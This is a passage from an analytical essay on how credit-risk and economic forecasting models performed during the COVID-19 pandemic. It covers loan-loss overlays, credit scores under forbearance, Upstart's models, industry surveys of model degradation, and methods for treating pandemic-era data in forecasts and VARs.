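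Payment holidays were especially awkward under IFRS 9 because a bank had to decide whether a borrower who took one had become significantly riskier. If so, the bank had to provide for expected losses over the remaining life of the loan instead of only the next 12 months. A constant 5.6% annual risk of default adds up to about 25% over five years, so the decision could change the provision substantially. A bank that treated every payment holiday as a sign of trouble would have set aside far too much, while one that ignored them all could have missed real losses.

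Bank staff can override a modelled reserve with a manual adjustment, often called an overlay. In the $1 billion example, the modelled reserve is $28 million in April 2020. If staff expect income support to prevent two-thirds of the extra $18 million in losses, they subtract $12 million and set aside $16 million. A year later, with unemployment at 6%, the model predicts defaults of 2.4% and a loss of $12 million. Staff may add $5 million, because some borrowers on payment holidays will probably default when the holidays end. Both adjustments are made because the model has no input for this support.

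These overlays are hard to check, because a bank may wait years to learn whether its reserve was right. If the reserve was too large, the bank later releases the surplus, which raises its reported profit. Overlays therefore give managers some room to move profit from one year to another.

In the *May 2020 Market Pulse Series* (2020) from Equifax, a major American credit bureau, a questioner noted that lenders were setting aside huge sums although delinquencies had barely risen, and asked why the estimated share of credit cards with deferred payments had gone from under 1% to almost 3% in a week. The economist Amy Crews Cutts replied that the data were messy, partly because the CARES Act had not created a standard code for loans with deferred payments. Banks were therefore adjusting their models without reliably knowing how many borrowers had paused payments.

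### Why credit scores rose

The average FICO score rose from 706 in April 2019 to 708 in April 2020 and 716 in April 2021, according to a FICO presentation (2021). The share of people who had been at least 30 days late on a payment in the past year fell from 19.6% to 15%. Average credit-card balances fell from $6,277 to $5,591. People also used less of their credit limits, which raises a score. Forbearance did not affect the calculation, so a borrower who paused payments looked much like one who had paid.

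Researchers in the Federal Reserve system disagreed about how much forbearance contributed to the change in credit scores. A note from the Federal Reserve (2021) attributed much of the fall in the number of people with low scores to forbearance, and warned that this fall might not mean households had become safer borrowers. Kowalik, Liu and Wang, two of whom worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, concluded that forbearance was not a main cause of the overall change in scores.

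New York Fed figures help explain the disagreement. Insurance Journal's *Fed Warns Credit Scores ‘May Lose Some Power’ After Covid* (2021) reports that scores rose by 14 points among people with a mortgage in forbearance and by 7 points among others. About 13% of mortgage borrowers had been in forbearance for at least a month, so their extra 7 points added less than one point to the average for all mortgage borrowers (0.13 × 7 = 0.9). This calculation probably understates the effect, because without forbearance some of these borrowers would have missed payments and lost points. Forbearance could still have had a modest effect on the average while making some individual scores misleading.

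### Whether scores still ranked borrowers

FICO argues in a post on "FICO drift" that its score continued to rank borrowers well. The company measures repayment odds as the number of people who keep paying for each one who falls at least 90 days behind within a year. On existing credit cards, the odds at a given score peaked early in the pandemic and later fell back towards their old level, but people with higher scores remained more likely to repay throughout.

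A lender that used old odds to set interest rates or reserves could still make large mistakes. Suppose 4% of borrowers with a score of 680 normally default, and support lowers that rate to 2%. A lender that keeps its old estimate expects twice as many defaults as it gets. If it recalibrates its model on 2021 data and the rate returns to 4% when support ends, it expects half as many defaults as it gets.

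FICO has an interest in defending its product, but some independent evidence also supports its position. *On the Convergence of Credit Risk in Current Consumer Automobile Loans* (2022) followed 58,118 American car loans issued in 2017. Around the spring of 2020, the monthly default rate jumped for the three riskiest groups of borrowers but hardly changed for the two safest. The jump seems to conflict with the fall in car-loan delinquencies that Dettling and Lambie-Hanson found. But the loans in the study had been packaged into bonds and were all about three years old, so they may not represent car loans in general.

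*Predicting Consumer Default* (2019) found that credit scores ranked borrowers noticeably less well during the 2007 to 2009 crisis, while the ranking from the researchers' own deep-learning model stayed stable.

Hiding missed payments can also make a credit score worse at ranking borrowers by risk. In *Why Addition Is Better Than Subtraction*, Turner, Walker and Moore (2021) simulated removing negative information from 10 million credit records from 2010 and 2017. Scores rose on average and became less accurate. The CARES Act protected only some loans, so it probably affected accuracy less than the simulated blanket removal.

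### Hidden risk

When support ended, some people with improved scores might turn out to be as risky as before. Sánchez and Mori (2023), at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, tested this idea in *The Role of Credit Scores*. Each quarter, they compared the credit-card delinquency rate of the whole population with that of people whose score had been below 600 three years earlier but above 600 one year earlier. Before the pandemic, the two rates had followed similar patterns. For people whose scores improved during the pandemic, the gap became wider than in the past and stayed wide.

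Sánchez and Mori call this evidence suggestive. Prices and interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, which would have hurt people with little savings even if their scores had been accurate in 2021. A better test of the two explanations would compare people whose missed payments had been hidden with people who had paid down their cards.

FICO expected little change in the average score when relief programmes ended, because just under 2 million homeowners were still in forbearance, compared with more than 200 million people with a score (Fortune, 2021). This comparison is a good reason to expect a stable average, but it is weak evidence about the small group that Sánchez and Mori studied. Kowalik proposed another test in *Why did credit scores rise for households with low credit ratings* (Blanco, 2021). If scores levelled off or fell slightly as people began to spend more on their cards, that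 would suggest they still reflected people's ability to pay.

Mortgages provide less support for the idea of hidden risk. In *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026), the default rate was 0.68% for the American mortgages made in 2020 and 1.00% for those made in 2021, compared with 0.83% to 0.89% for the earlier loans used to develop the model. Adding economic data improved the model's AUC on the pandemic loans by less than half a percentage point. But defaults in these records may not be comparable with earlier ones, because 7.2% of the observation periods for loans from early 2020 contain codes for forbearance or similar relief, a share that fell to about 0.5% by 2021.

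### Upstart

Around 35% of banks surveyed for the Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021) said the pandemic had hurt their models, but individual lenders rarely published error figures. Upstart, an American company that uses machine learning to assess borrowers for banks and investors, attracted more scrutiny than most. According to its *Form 10-K* for 2022, its models used more than 1,500 variables and had been trained on 44.4 million repayment events.

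In March 2022, S&P Global (2022) reported that an analyst at Wedbush Securities had downgraded Upstart's shares because delinquencies were worsening on bonds backed by its 2021 loans. Upstart's chief executive, Dave Girouard, later compared the end of government support to "a simulated recession" for its borrowers. If Upstart's models were trained partly on data from months when support kept defaults low, they would have underestimated the risk of loans whose repayments came due after that support ended.

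Girouard defended the models in remarks published by Upstart (2023). He said they still separated good borrowers from bad much better than a model based on FICO scores, and that lenders' portfolios of Upstart loans had met or exceeded expectations since 2018. Both claims could be true even if the 2021 bonds did badly. A model can rank borrowers well and still misjudge how many will default, and a lender's loans from several years may do well overall despite one bad year.

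The number of Upstart loans fell by 14% in 2022, and the company's revenue in the last quarter fell 52% from a year earlier, to $147 million. It cut about a fifth of its staff. The drop in business doesn't measure the model's error, because interest rates were also rising quickly and many banks and investors had reduced their lending. Upstart depended heavily on them, since it funded only 10% of its 2022 loans from its own balance sheet.

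Investors sued Upstart, alleging in one complaint that its model could not adequately account for economic factors such as interest rates, according to a summary by the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse. The plaintiffs dropped that case in July 2022, but a related one continued in Ohio. In September 2023 a judge let some claims about Upstart's statements proceed and dismissed others, according to Bloomberg's *Lending Platform Upstart Loses Bid to Escape Investors’ AI Suit* (2023). The judge did not decide whether the model had failed.

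Upstart responded by making its models more sensitive to the economy. It developed the Upstart Macro Index, a monthly estimate of how conditions such as inflation and unemployment are affecting repayments. When the index rose slightly in the summer of 2025, the models approved fewer applicants and set higher rates. The share of applications that became loans fell from 23.9% to 20.6% in one quarter, according to Upstart (2025). American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* reported that lending came to about $2.9 billion, below the $3.3 billion analysts had expected.

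Upstart conceded that its newest model had "overreacted", but in a press release the same day it described the platform as "performing exactly as designed" (Upstart, 2025). Both statements can be true if the design was too sensitive. Investors filed another suit in April 2026, alleging that Upstart had hidden the problem (The D&O Diary, *Lending Platform Hit with AI-Related Securities Suit*, 2026).

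The Kalman filters used for French electricity involved the same trade-off between speed and stability, but Upstart will find it harder to choose the right setting because it has to wait for loans to mature and will never learn whether most of the people it turned away would have repaid.

### Chinese credit spreads

Some credit models did well during the pandemic. *Predicting Credit Spreads and Ratings with Machine Learning* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) forecast credit spreads on Chinese companies' bonds one month ahead. A credit spread is the extra yield investors demand for holding a company's bond instead of a government bond, and it usually rises when they think a default has become more likely.

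The researchers used up to 167 inputs, including company accounts, economic data and corporate governance measures. They refitted seven machine-learning models every month on the previous six months of data. Their benchmark was a simple regression that used only ratings from Chinese credit-rating agencies. The table shows mean absolute errors, probably in percentage points of yield, for models with all the inputs.

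| | July 2012 to December 2023 | 2020 to 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings benchmark | 1.141 | 1.312 |
| Average of the seven models | 0.861 | 1.008 |
| Best model (XGBoost) | 0.687 | 0.750 |

All seven models beat the benchmark in the pandemic years of 2020 to 2022, with an average error 23% lower than the benchmark's. Their average error in those years was 17% higher than over the whole period. Most of their advantage over the benchmark came from inputs such as corporate governance. Without those inputs, the average error was 1.280, and four of the seven models had a larger error than the benchmark.

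The benchmark was also fairly weak. Wu and colleagues preferred it to the Altman Z-score, an older formula based on company accounts, and wrote that it had lower errors. In their table, the Altman formula has slightly lower errors, although the benchmark does better on a different measure of fit.

Credit spreads are easier to track during a shock than defaults because bond prices supply new outcomes every month. A model that forecasts spreads can adapt as soon as investors reassess risk, even if no company has defaulted yet. A lender that tried the same six-month window on household loans would have trained on records in which forbearance had hidden many missed payments. The Chinese test also averages results over three years, so it doesn't show how the models performed in February 2020, when their training windows still contained almost entirely pre-pandemic data.

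### Diagnosing a falling score

Banks often monitor a credit score with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, which measures how well the score separates defaulters from other borrowers. If 60% of defaulters but only 20% of other borrowers score below 640, the gap at that score is 40 percentage points. KS is the largest such gap at any score. American supervisors expect banks to investigate when a model's performance worsens, but a fall in KS can have several causes.

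Wang (2026), in *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration*, proposes testing them in a fixed order:

1. Resample the old and new data many times to estimate how much of the fall could be chance. Suppose a bank investigates any fall of more than 10%. If the plausible range is a fall of 12% to 25%, the bank continues. If it is 4% to 18%, the decline is real but may be below the limit, so the bank only checks more often.
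2. Compare products that the bank sold in both periods, and reweight the old data to match the new mix. If credit cards have grown from 20% to 50% of accounts, each old card account counts 2.5 times and every other account 0.625 times.
3. Reweight the old data again so that borrowers' characteristics match those of current borrowers. If KS on the reweighted data falls to about its current level, covariate shift explains the decline.
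4. Attribute any remaining decline to the model itself, probably because of concept drift.

The order in which the method tests for changes can affect the diagnosis. If a bank starts selling cards to younger customers, the change in products and the change in customers overlap. The method assigns the shared effect to the products because it tests them first. Wang, who validates models at Citigroup, tested the method on simulated data.

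The method would not have caught the main failure of 2020. Adding the same amount to every borrower's log-odds leaves KS unchanged, so a loan-loss model could predict four times as many defaults as occurred without triggering the alarm. Banks therefore also need to compare predicted with actual default rates. Both checks depend on accurate default records. If forbearance hides defaults among some borrowers, banks following the fourth step could mistake a change in how lenders report missed payments for a fault in the model.

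## Surveys of how many models degraded

Measurements from single firms, such as the airline whose add-on model became no better than guessing, can't show how common such failures were. In 2020 several organisations surveyed firms to find out. The two most quoted figures, 35% and 72%, come from surveys with different questions and different respondents, so the apparent conflict between them may not be real.

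### The Bank of England's 26 banks

In August 2020 the Bank of England sent a voluntary survey to banks and insurers it regulates. *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020) reported the results. The Bank received 32 replies: 17 from UK banks, nine from foreign banks operating in Britain and six from insurers. It left out the insurers because six were too few to represent their sector. The remaining 26 banks held about 88% of all UK bank assets and included all of the most significant banks.

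In one question, the researchers asked banks what "issues (opportunities and challenges)" the pandemic had caused for their existing machine-learning and other data-science applications. The 11 items listed included model performance, funding, hiring and data supply. Around 35% of banks reported a negative effect on model performance, which corresponds to nine out of 26. The researchers thought the likely cause was large movements in unemployment, mortgage forbearance and similar variables, which meant banks had to recalibrate traditional models too.

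The 35% is a share of banks, not of models. Suppose each of the 26 banks ran 20 models. If one model got worse at each of nine banks, 35% of banks would report harm, but fewer than 2% of models (9 of 520) would be affected. If every model at those nine banks got worse, 35% of models would be affected. The survey results fit either case. Bholat and colleagues also warned that the answers don't show how large the effects were, beyond "small" or "large", or how much they mattered to a bank's finances.

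Half of the banks said that machine learning and data science had become more important to their future operations, and none said less important. This is compatible with the first result because banks were using machine learning to handle a surge in customer enquiries and applications for government-backed loans, and that work can be worth expanding even while a credit model needs repair.

Central Banking's *Covid-19 highlighted machine learning model limits* describes this survey's sample as 32 UK banks, but the 32 include insurers and foreign banks.

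### Refinitiv's 72%

The higher figure comes from *The Rise of the Data Scientist*, a 2020 report by the financial data provider Refinitiv. Its survey included more than 400 telephone interviews with data scientists, quantitative analysts and technology managers at banks, brokers and investment firms around the world, according to A-Team Insight's *Research Puts Data Scientists and Machine Learning at Heart of Business Strategy*.

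Accounts of the survey differ on what the 72% measures. West, in *New Refinitiv research reveals machine learning is maturing in finance*, wrote that "72 percent of firms' models were negatively impacted", which could mean 72% of models or the models of 72% of firms. West ran Refinitiv's research unit, so the ambiguity began with the company. A-Team Insight reported the figure as the share of firms that said their models had been negatively affected, as did The Trade's *Buy-side lags behind sell-side in adoption of machine learning and artificial intelligence*. Chatterjee wrote for Reuters that the pandemic had hurt 72% of investors who use quantitative models. Alpha Events' *Retraining ML models post-pandemic* shortened this to 72% of investors.

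The figure is almost certainly a share of firms rather than of models. People in a telephone interview can say whether their firm's models have suffered, but they are unlikely to have counted the good and bad ones for Refinitiv. The Reuters version is probably also wrong about who answered. In Refinitiv's previous survey, described in *Smarter Humans. Smarter Machines* (2019), 320 of the 447 interviews were with people at banks and brokers, and only 23 were with people at hedge funds. A firm's models can also get worse without the firm losing money.

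In *COVID-19 Increases Investment In AI/ML*, Basar (2020) reported that 12% of firms had declared their models obsolete and 15% were building new ones, and dated the harm to the second quarter of 2020. If these are shares of all the firms, at most one in six of the 72% that reported harm had declared their models obsolete, so many of the others probably thought they could repair theirs.

Refinitiv didn't say how much worse a model had to get before it counted as harmed. The company also had an interest in the results because it sells data, and its report said the main problem was a failure to adapt quickly and add new data sets.

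### McKinsey and Big Data LDN

The consultancy McKinsey surveyed companies in many industries online from 9 to 19 June 2020. Of the 2,395 respondents, 1,151 worked at organisations that used AI in at least one business function. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2020* (2020) charts the functions in which models had "misperformed" since the crisis began, but does not define the term or give an overall figure.

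The chart covers "high performers", meaning companies that attributed at least 20% of their 2019 operating profit to AI. Of the respondents from these companies, 32% reported misperforming models in marketing and sales, 21% in product development and 19% in service operations. Each percentage excludes companies that didn't use AI in that function. Only 81 people from high performers answered a nearby question about investment, so the 32% probably represents 26 people or fewer.

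High performers and companies that used AI more widely reported more trouble than other companies. Most high performers had nevertheless increased their investment in AI in response to the pandemic. Like the Bank's results, this suggests that poor model performance did not lead firms to abandon AI.

The most dramatic headlines came from a survey of 250 British data leaders by Big Data LDN, which runs a large data-industry event. Health Tech World's *COVID has made our AI models redundant* (2020) blamed the pandemic, but ITPro's *COVID-19 and Brexit are rendering AI models redundant* also blamed Brexit, so the survey is poor evidence about the pandemic alone. The respondents were also a select group. Health Tech World described them as among the country's most influential data leaders. "Redundant" could also mean that a model only needed new data.

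### Why the percentages differ

| Survey | Who answered | Result | What the percentage counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England, August 2020 | 26 banks | About 35% | Banks reporting a negative effect on model performance |
| Refinitiv, 2020 | Over 400 people in finance | 72% | Almost certainly firms whose models had suffered |
| McKinsey, June 2020 | High performers using AI in marketing and sales | 32% | Respondents reporting misperforming models in that function |

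A firm with more models is more likely to have at least one that fails. If each model has a chance p of getting noticeably worse, independently of the others, the share of firms with n models that will have something to report is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each model independently had a 2% chance of failing, 35% of firms with 21 models and 72% of firms with 63 would have at least one failure. The Bank's figure and Refinitiv's could therefore both be right even if individual models failed equally often in the two groups. In a pandemic, models at the same firm tend to fail together, so these exact percentages are unrealistic, but firms with more models would still have had more chances of a failure. This may also be why McKinsey found more trouble at companies that used more AI.

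Refinitiv's sample probably leaned towards such firms. For its previous survey, the company interviewed people only at institutions with annual revenue above $1 billion, and 98% of them worked at organisations already using machine learning. If the 2020 survey followed the same rules, it left out small firms with one or two models and firms with none.

Who asked the questions may also have affected the answers. The Bank sent its questions through each bank's supervisors, and a bank might hesitate to tell its supervisor that its models were failing. Refinitiv's respondents had less reason to hesitate. Their job titles could also have mattered, since Refinitiv noted in 2019 that senior executives might be overstating how much machine learning their companies used.

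Firms can also report only the declines they notice. McKinsey found that 53% of high performers tracked the performance of their models, compared with 29% of other companies. Suppose models had got worse at 60% of companies in each group, and only companies that tracked performance noticed. Then 32% of high performers and 17% of the others would report a problem. Better-run companies can therefore appear to have had more trouble than others. The actual distortion was probably smaller than in this example, because companies sometimes learn of a failure from customers or staff.

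Other failures stayed hidden because loan defaults take months to appear and payment holidays delayed them further. When banks answered the Bank of England's survey in August 2020, they could judge a fraud or customer-service model much better than a new credit model.

Some errors instead exaggerate the pandemic's effect. Models also decline in ordinary years, and a manager who found a bad one in the summer of 2020 could easily have blamed the pandemic. None of the surveys had a 2019 figure for comparison, so an unknown part of the reported harm would have occurred without the pandemic.

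### The claim that 91% of models degrade

Companies that sell monitoring software often cite a much higher figure, 91%. Fiddler AI's *91% of ML Models Degrade Over Time* presents this as a finding about machine-learning models in general, from researchers at Harvard, MIT, the University of Monterrey and Cambridge. (The study lists no one from the University of Cambridge, but MIT and another listed institute are in Cambridge, Massachusetts.) NannyML (2023), another monitoring company, also publicised the study and wrote that it counts a large enough drop in performance as a model failure.

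The figure comes from a simulation by Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*. They used 32 datasets: flight delays at 15 American airports, the share prices of 11 companies, waiting times at four hospital clinics, and the temperature and humidity in Basel. On each dataset they tested four standard types of model, which makes 128 pairs of a model and a dataset. The test had four steps:

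1. Choose a random date and train the model on the year of data before it.
2. Measure the model's mean squared error on test data from around that date.
3. Without retraining, measure the error again on data from a randomly chosen later time.
4. Divide the later error by the first one.

The researchers ran 20,000 of these trials and plotted the ratio against the model's age. A ratio of 1 means the model is as accurate as when it was new, and a ratio of 2 means the squared error has doubled, so the typical error is about 41% larger.

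The paper reports degradation in 91% of the 128 pairs but doesn't specify how far the ratio had to rise to count. In its examples, some models stayed accurate for several years. In one case, a neural network worked well for a year and then deteriorated abruptly, while a simple linear model trained on the same data remained accurate. In other cases, the average error hardly grew, but individual errors became much less predictable.

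This test could not have measured the effect of the pandemic. Vela and colleagues chose datasets without abrupt changes because they wanted to know whether models degrade over time even when the data look stable. The flight records, which supplied almost half the datasets, also end in 2018.

The 91% figure is also not an estimate for models in use at companies. The 128 pairs are not a sample of deployed models, since 26 of the 32 datasets are about flight delays or share prices. The study never updated its simulated models, whereas many firms retrain theirs daily or monthly. And a count of models that got worse doesn't show how much worse they got. Most of the models in Zanotti's Walmart tests lost so little accuracy that they could count as degraded under a loose definition and still be good enough to use.

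The study is more useful as a reason to interpret the surveys cautiously. If models often get worse in normal conditions, a firm whose model got worse during the pandemic can't assume that the pandemic was the cause.

### Later surveys

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers, have continued to survey firms about AI. The questionnaire for the Bank of England's *Machine learning in UK financial services* (2022) went to 168 firms, and 71 replied. According to the report, firms already using machine learning may have been more likely to respond, and the results should not be treated as representative of the whole industry.

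The next survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), asked 118 firms how they monitor their models. Among those using AI, 88% tracked accuracy or similar measures and 72% tracked robustness and stability. Most of these firms could therefore have noticed a decline, but these answers don't show how many did. Among firms using or planning to use AI, 34% said they completely understood the AI technologies they used, and 46% said they partly understood them.

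The fourth survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), came out in October 2026. Any firm could choose to take part, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026), so firms with an interest in AI may again have been more likely to answer. About 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Financial Times's coverage. Jakubowski's *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (2026) focused on how many firms use AI and how few let it trade by itself.

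Neither article reports whether models had become less accurate, and it is unclear whether the survey covered this. Many firms might have struggled to answer. According to 凤凰网, outside suppliers provide 53% of the AI systems that firms consider most important, but only 24% of firms say they understand these suppliers' systems in depth, and 81% rely mainly on the suppliers' assurances that the systems are safe.

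## What to do with pandemic data when retraining

A firm that retrained a failing model in 2020 had to decide what to do with the records from the pandemic. They showed real customer behaviour, but nobody knew how much of the new behaviour would last, so every way of handling the records relied on a guess about the future. Economists faced the same choice with figures for jobs and spending. They published most of the comparisons between methods, probably because their data are public and most company data are not.

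### Six ways to treat the same three months

Suppose a shop sells 98, 102, 100, 97, 103, 100, 99, 101 and 100 packs of a product in the nine months to February 2020. In the lockdown months of March, April and May it sells 40, 20 and 30. The table shows six ways to forecast June's sales from these figures. Five come from *Forecasting interrupted time series* (Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar, 2024).

| Treatment of the lockdown months | What it assumes about the future | Forecast for June |
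|---|---|---|
| Keep them as ordinary data | Such months will recur as often as they did in the data | 82.5 |
| Delete them | Sales will return to the old pattern | 100 |
| Mark them with an indicator | The old pattern holds outside lockdowns, and lockdowns resemble each other | 100, or 30 in a lockdown |
| Give them a tenth of the normal weight | The old pattern will mostly return | 97.7 |
| Replace them with an estimate of normal sales (100) | Sales will return to the old pattern | 100 |
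| Let the level change, correcting half of each month's error | The latest months are the best guide | 37.5 |

The first five forecasts are averages. Keeping the data mixes two different situations in the average and gives 82.5, a level at which the shop has never sold.

An indicator is an extra input that equals 1 in the lockdown months and 0 in all others. The model estimates normal sales from the unmarked months and a lockdown effect of −70 from the marked ones. Its forecast for a normal June is the same as if the shop had deleted the lockdown months, but it can also forecast sales during another lockdown. Deleting and marking both require someone to decide when the disruption began and ended.

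The last treatment, which includes the Kalman filters used for French electricity, doesn't require specifying any dates. Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar recommend it when there is no reason to expect the old pattern to return. It has the same trade-off between speed and stability as those filters.

Forecasters can also average the forecasts from several treatments of the pandemic data. Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar note that this mixes forecasts with different aims, since some treatments predict what will happen and others predict what would have happened without the disruption. Averaging a forecast of 37.5 with one of 100 gives about 69, which is a good forecast only if sales are about halfway back to normal.

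The treatments also differ in how certain their forecasts look. This table gives a rough 95% range for a June without a lockdown, calculated as the forecast plus or minus two standard deviations.

| Treatment | Forecast | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 82.5 | 19 to 146 |
| Mark | 100 | 90 to 110 |
| Delete | 100 | 96 to 104 |
| Replace | 100 | 97 to 103 |

Replacing the data gives the narrowest range because the model treats three invented months as evidence that sales are stable. Deleting the data gives a range almost as narrow. If shops reopen gradually and June sales are 80, only the first range includes that figure.

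Some models allow the normal level of sales to drift over time. Deleting three months of data widens these models' forecast range, because the level may have moved during the gap. But the range widens only by as much as sales drifted in ordinary times, which is far less than they moved in 2020.

### Keeping the lockdown out of the calendar

Many models estimate a separate effect for each month of the year, and one unusual month can distort that estimate. If a shop sold 100 packs in April 2018, 100 in April 2019 and 20 in April 2020, its average for April is 73. A model trained on all three figures will predict that sales fall by about a quarter every April.

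Statistical offices had to prevent this when they published seasonally adjusted figures, from which they remove the usual effect of the time of year. Eurostat's *Guidance on time series treatment in the context of the COVID-19 crisis* (2020), dated 26 March, told them to model the crisis as an outlier, which is a value outside the normal pattern. There were three main types to choose from:

- an additive outlier affects a single period
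- a transitory change fades over several periods
- a level shift lasts

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, advised starting with at least an additive outlier and changing the type later if necessary, because one unusual month looks the same whether or not the change will last. Offices that already expected an effect on the underlying trend could use a level shift immediately. Eurostat warned against using a seasonal outlier, because it would imply that a similar outbreak happened at the same time every year.

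When New Zealand's official statisticians processed figures for the June quarter of 2020, their standard software attributed too much of the pandemic shock to the trend and the season, according to Scoop's *Update On COVID-19 And Seasonal Adjustment*. This would have forced large revisions to earlier figures, so the statisticians marked the affected values as additive outliers.

Prophet, a free forecasting tool developed at Facebook, can distort seasonal patterns in the same way. *Modeling outliers as special events*, from Packt's textbook on the tool, suggests treating unusual dates as a holiday if they have an outside cause that isn't expected to recur. Prophet then estimates a separate effect for those dates and leaves its trend and seasonal pattern unchanged. For outliers that distort the seasonal pattern or make the forecast range much wider, the textbook recommends deleting the data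 instead. This works only if other years have data for the same months, which would rule it out for spring 2020 data from a shop that opened in June 2019 and has no other spring on record.

### The same pattern with larger shocks

Economists often forecast with a vector autoregression, or VAR, which predicts each variable, such as unemployment or consumer spending, from recent values of all the variables. They call the prediction error a shock. In April 2020, US unemployment rose by about 10 percentage points, roughly a hundred times its typical monthly change.

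Lenza and Primiceri (2020), in *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, assumed that the economy still worked in the usual way but that the shocks were much larger. Their model is:

y(t) = C + B₁ y(t−1) + … + Bₚ y(t−p) + s(t) × ε(t)

Here y(t) is the list of figures for month t, C and the Bs are numbers that the model estimates, and ε(t) is a shock of ordinary size. The factor s(t) multiplies the shocks to all variables equally. It is 1 until February 2020 and has a separate value for each of the next three months. After that it decays towards 1:

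s, k months after May = 1 + (s in May − 1) × ρᵏ

On US data from December 1988 to May 2020, the estimated factors were about 17 for March, 70 for April and 20 for May. Lenza and Primiceri had no later data for estimating ρ, so they started from the assumption that the excess over 1 would shrink by 20% a month (ρ = 0.8). That gives a factor of about 16 in June and 5 in December.

A forecaster divides each month's data by that month's factor and then fits the model as usual. Because fitting uses squared errors, April 2020, with a factor of 70, gets 1/4,900 of the weight of an ordinary month. March, April and May together get less than 1% of the weight of one ordinary month. Deleting them should give almost the same estimates, and Lenza and Primiceri found that it did. Although they were only three of the 378 months, treating them as ordinary data made the model's predicted responses to a shock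 explode.

The two approaches gave broadly similar central forecasts but differed more in their uncertainty. Lenza and Primiceri forecast consumption, jobs and prices on the assumption that unemployment would follow a published consensus, falling to 9% by the end of 2020 and 7% by the end of 2021. The VAR without pandemic data gave ranges for consumption over the next few months that looked too narrow. It predicted that the shocks of June 2020 would be as small as those of 2019, whereas the new method predicted shocks about 16 times as large.

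Deleting the pandemic months can work for a central forecast but still understate uncertainty. Decades of earlier data can show how the variables usually move together, which is what the central forecast depends on. But the forecast range depends on how large the next shocks will be, and in the summer of 2020 the best evidence of that was in the deleted months.

Lenza and Primiceri didn't compare either set of ranges with what happened later, and the width of their own ranges depended on the assumed rate of decay. In 2020 they wrote that ignoring the pandemic data "vastly underestimates uncertainty". In the abstract of the published version, *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (2022), they wrote only that doing so "may underestimate uncertainty".

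### Leaving out four months

Schorfheide and Song (2021), in *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*, tested the simpler approach. From April 2020 to August 2021, they published monthly forecasts from a VAR of 11 US series. They fitted the model only on data up to January 2020 but started each forecast from the latest figures.

The first forecasts were poor. At the end of April, the model predicted that GDP would fall by 2.8% in the second quarter and that unemployment would average 5.2%. The actual figures were 9.4% and 13.1%. A month later, with the April data included, it predicted that unemployment would stay above 13% until the end of 2021, but it fell below 6%.

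Deleting the extreme months from the training data could not prevent this second error, because the forecasts still started from the April figures. In a simple model where each month's growth is half the previous month's, a 16% fall leads to forecasts of −8%, −4% and −2%. The forecasts are extreme even if the forecaster estimated the "half" entirely from calm data.

Keeping the pandemic data made the forecast worse in May. When the model was trained on all the data, its central forecast put GDP more than 40% below its December 2019 level by the end of 2020, compared with about 20% when the training data stopped in January.

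From July 2020, the forecasts were about as accurate as the median forecast in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey of economists. In some of these comparisons, the model had the advantage of using data published after the economists had replied. Luck may also have helped, because the model had learned from earlier recessions to predict slow recoveries, and the economic effects of the pandemic did last longer than many commentators had first expected.

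Schorfheide and Song then compared four treatments on forecasts made in January and July 2021:

- keeping all the data
- stopping in January 2020
- leaving out only March to June 2020
- using Lenza and Primiceri's method

All four gave similar central forecasts for unemployment and inflation, and for GDP only the last differed slightly. The ranges differed more. Ending the data in January 2020 gave the narrowest ranges, leaving out March to June 2020 gave slightly wider ones, and keeping all the data gave wider ones still. Lenza and Primiceri's method gave by far the widest, because the estimated factor decayed too slowly. Schorfheide and Song called its range for GDP unreasonably wide and recommended leaving out the four months and keeping what came after.

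The recommendation is convincing for central forecasts in 2021. The evidence on ranges is weaker, because Schorfheide and Song judged them from charts of a few forecasts. A 90% range should contain the outcome nine times out of ten, and one fairly calm year can't show whether it does. Their advice also depends on hindsight, because nobody knew in June 2020 that the extreme months were over.

### Letting the model find the outliers

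Both previous methods need a person to supply the date of the shock. In *Addressing COVID-19 Outliers in BVARs with Stochastic Volatility*, Carriero, Clark and colleagues (2022) wanted a model that could find extreme months by itself. They started from a VAR with stochastic volatility, in which the typical size of shocks changes gradually. Its weakness is that it treats every increase in volatility as lasting.

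Their version adds two kinds of temporary increase in the size of a variable's shocks. One is rare and multiplies the shocks in a single month by between 2 and 20. The other is smaller and more frequent. The model estimates from the data how often each kind occurs for each variable.

The two models differed clearly in their forecasts of payrolls (the number of people in jobs), which fell by about 15% in April 2020. The ordinary stochastic-volatility model's estimate of the size of payroll shocks rose from below 10 to nearly 60 in April and was still around 20 in September. The new model's estimate rose further, to about 90, but the model treated most of the rise as temporary. The lasting part peaked at about 12, so the new model's forecast ranges were much narrower than the ordinary model's.

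Untreated pandemic data badly distorted the central forecasts for May when the model assumed shocks of constant size. A VAR of this kind predicted that payrolls would fall at an annual rate of 136%, or about 11% in one month. The ordinary stochastic-volatility model predicted a fall at an annual rate of 17.8%, and the new model predicted 20.1%. Allowing volatility to change therefore removed most of the distortion, and the added treatment of outliers mainly improved the forecast ranges.

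Carriero and colleagues also tested a version that treats extreme values as missing. It removes any value that is further from the median than five times the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the data) and estimates a replacement. Unlike Schorfheide and Song's method, it also replaces an extreme value at the forecast's starting point. Its forecast ranges were mostly narrow.

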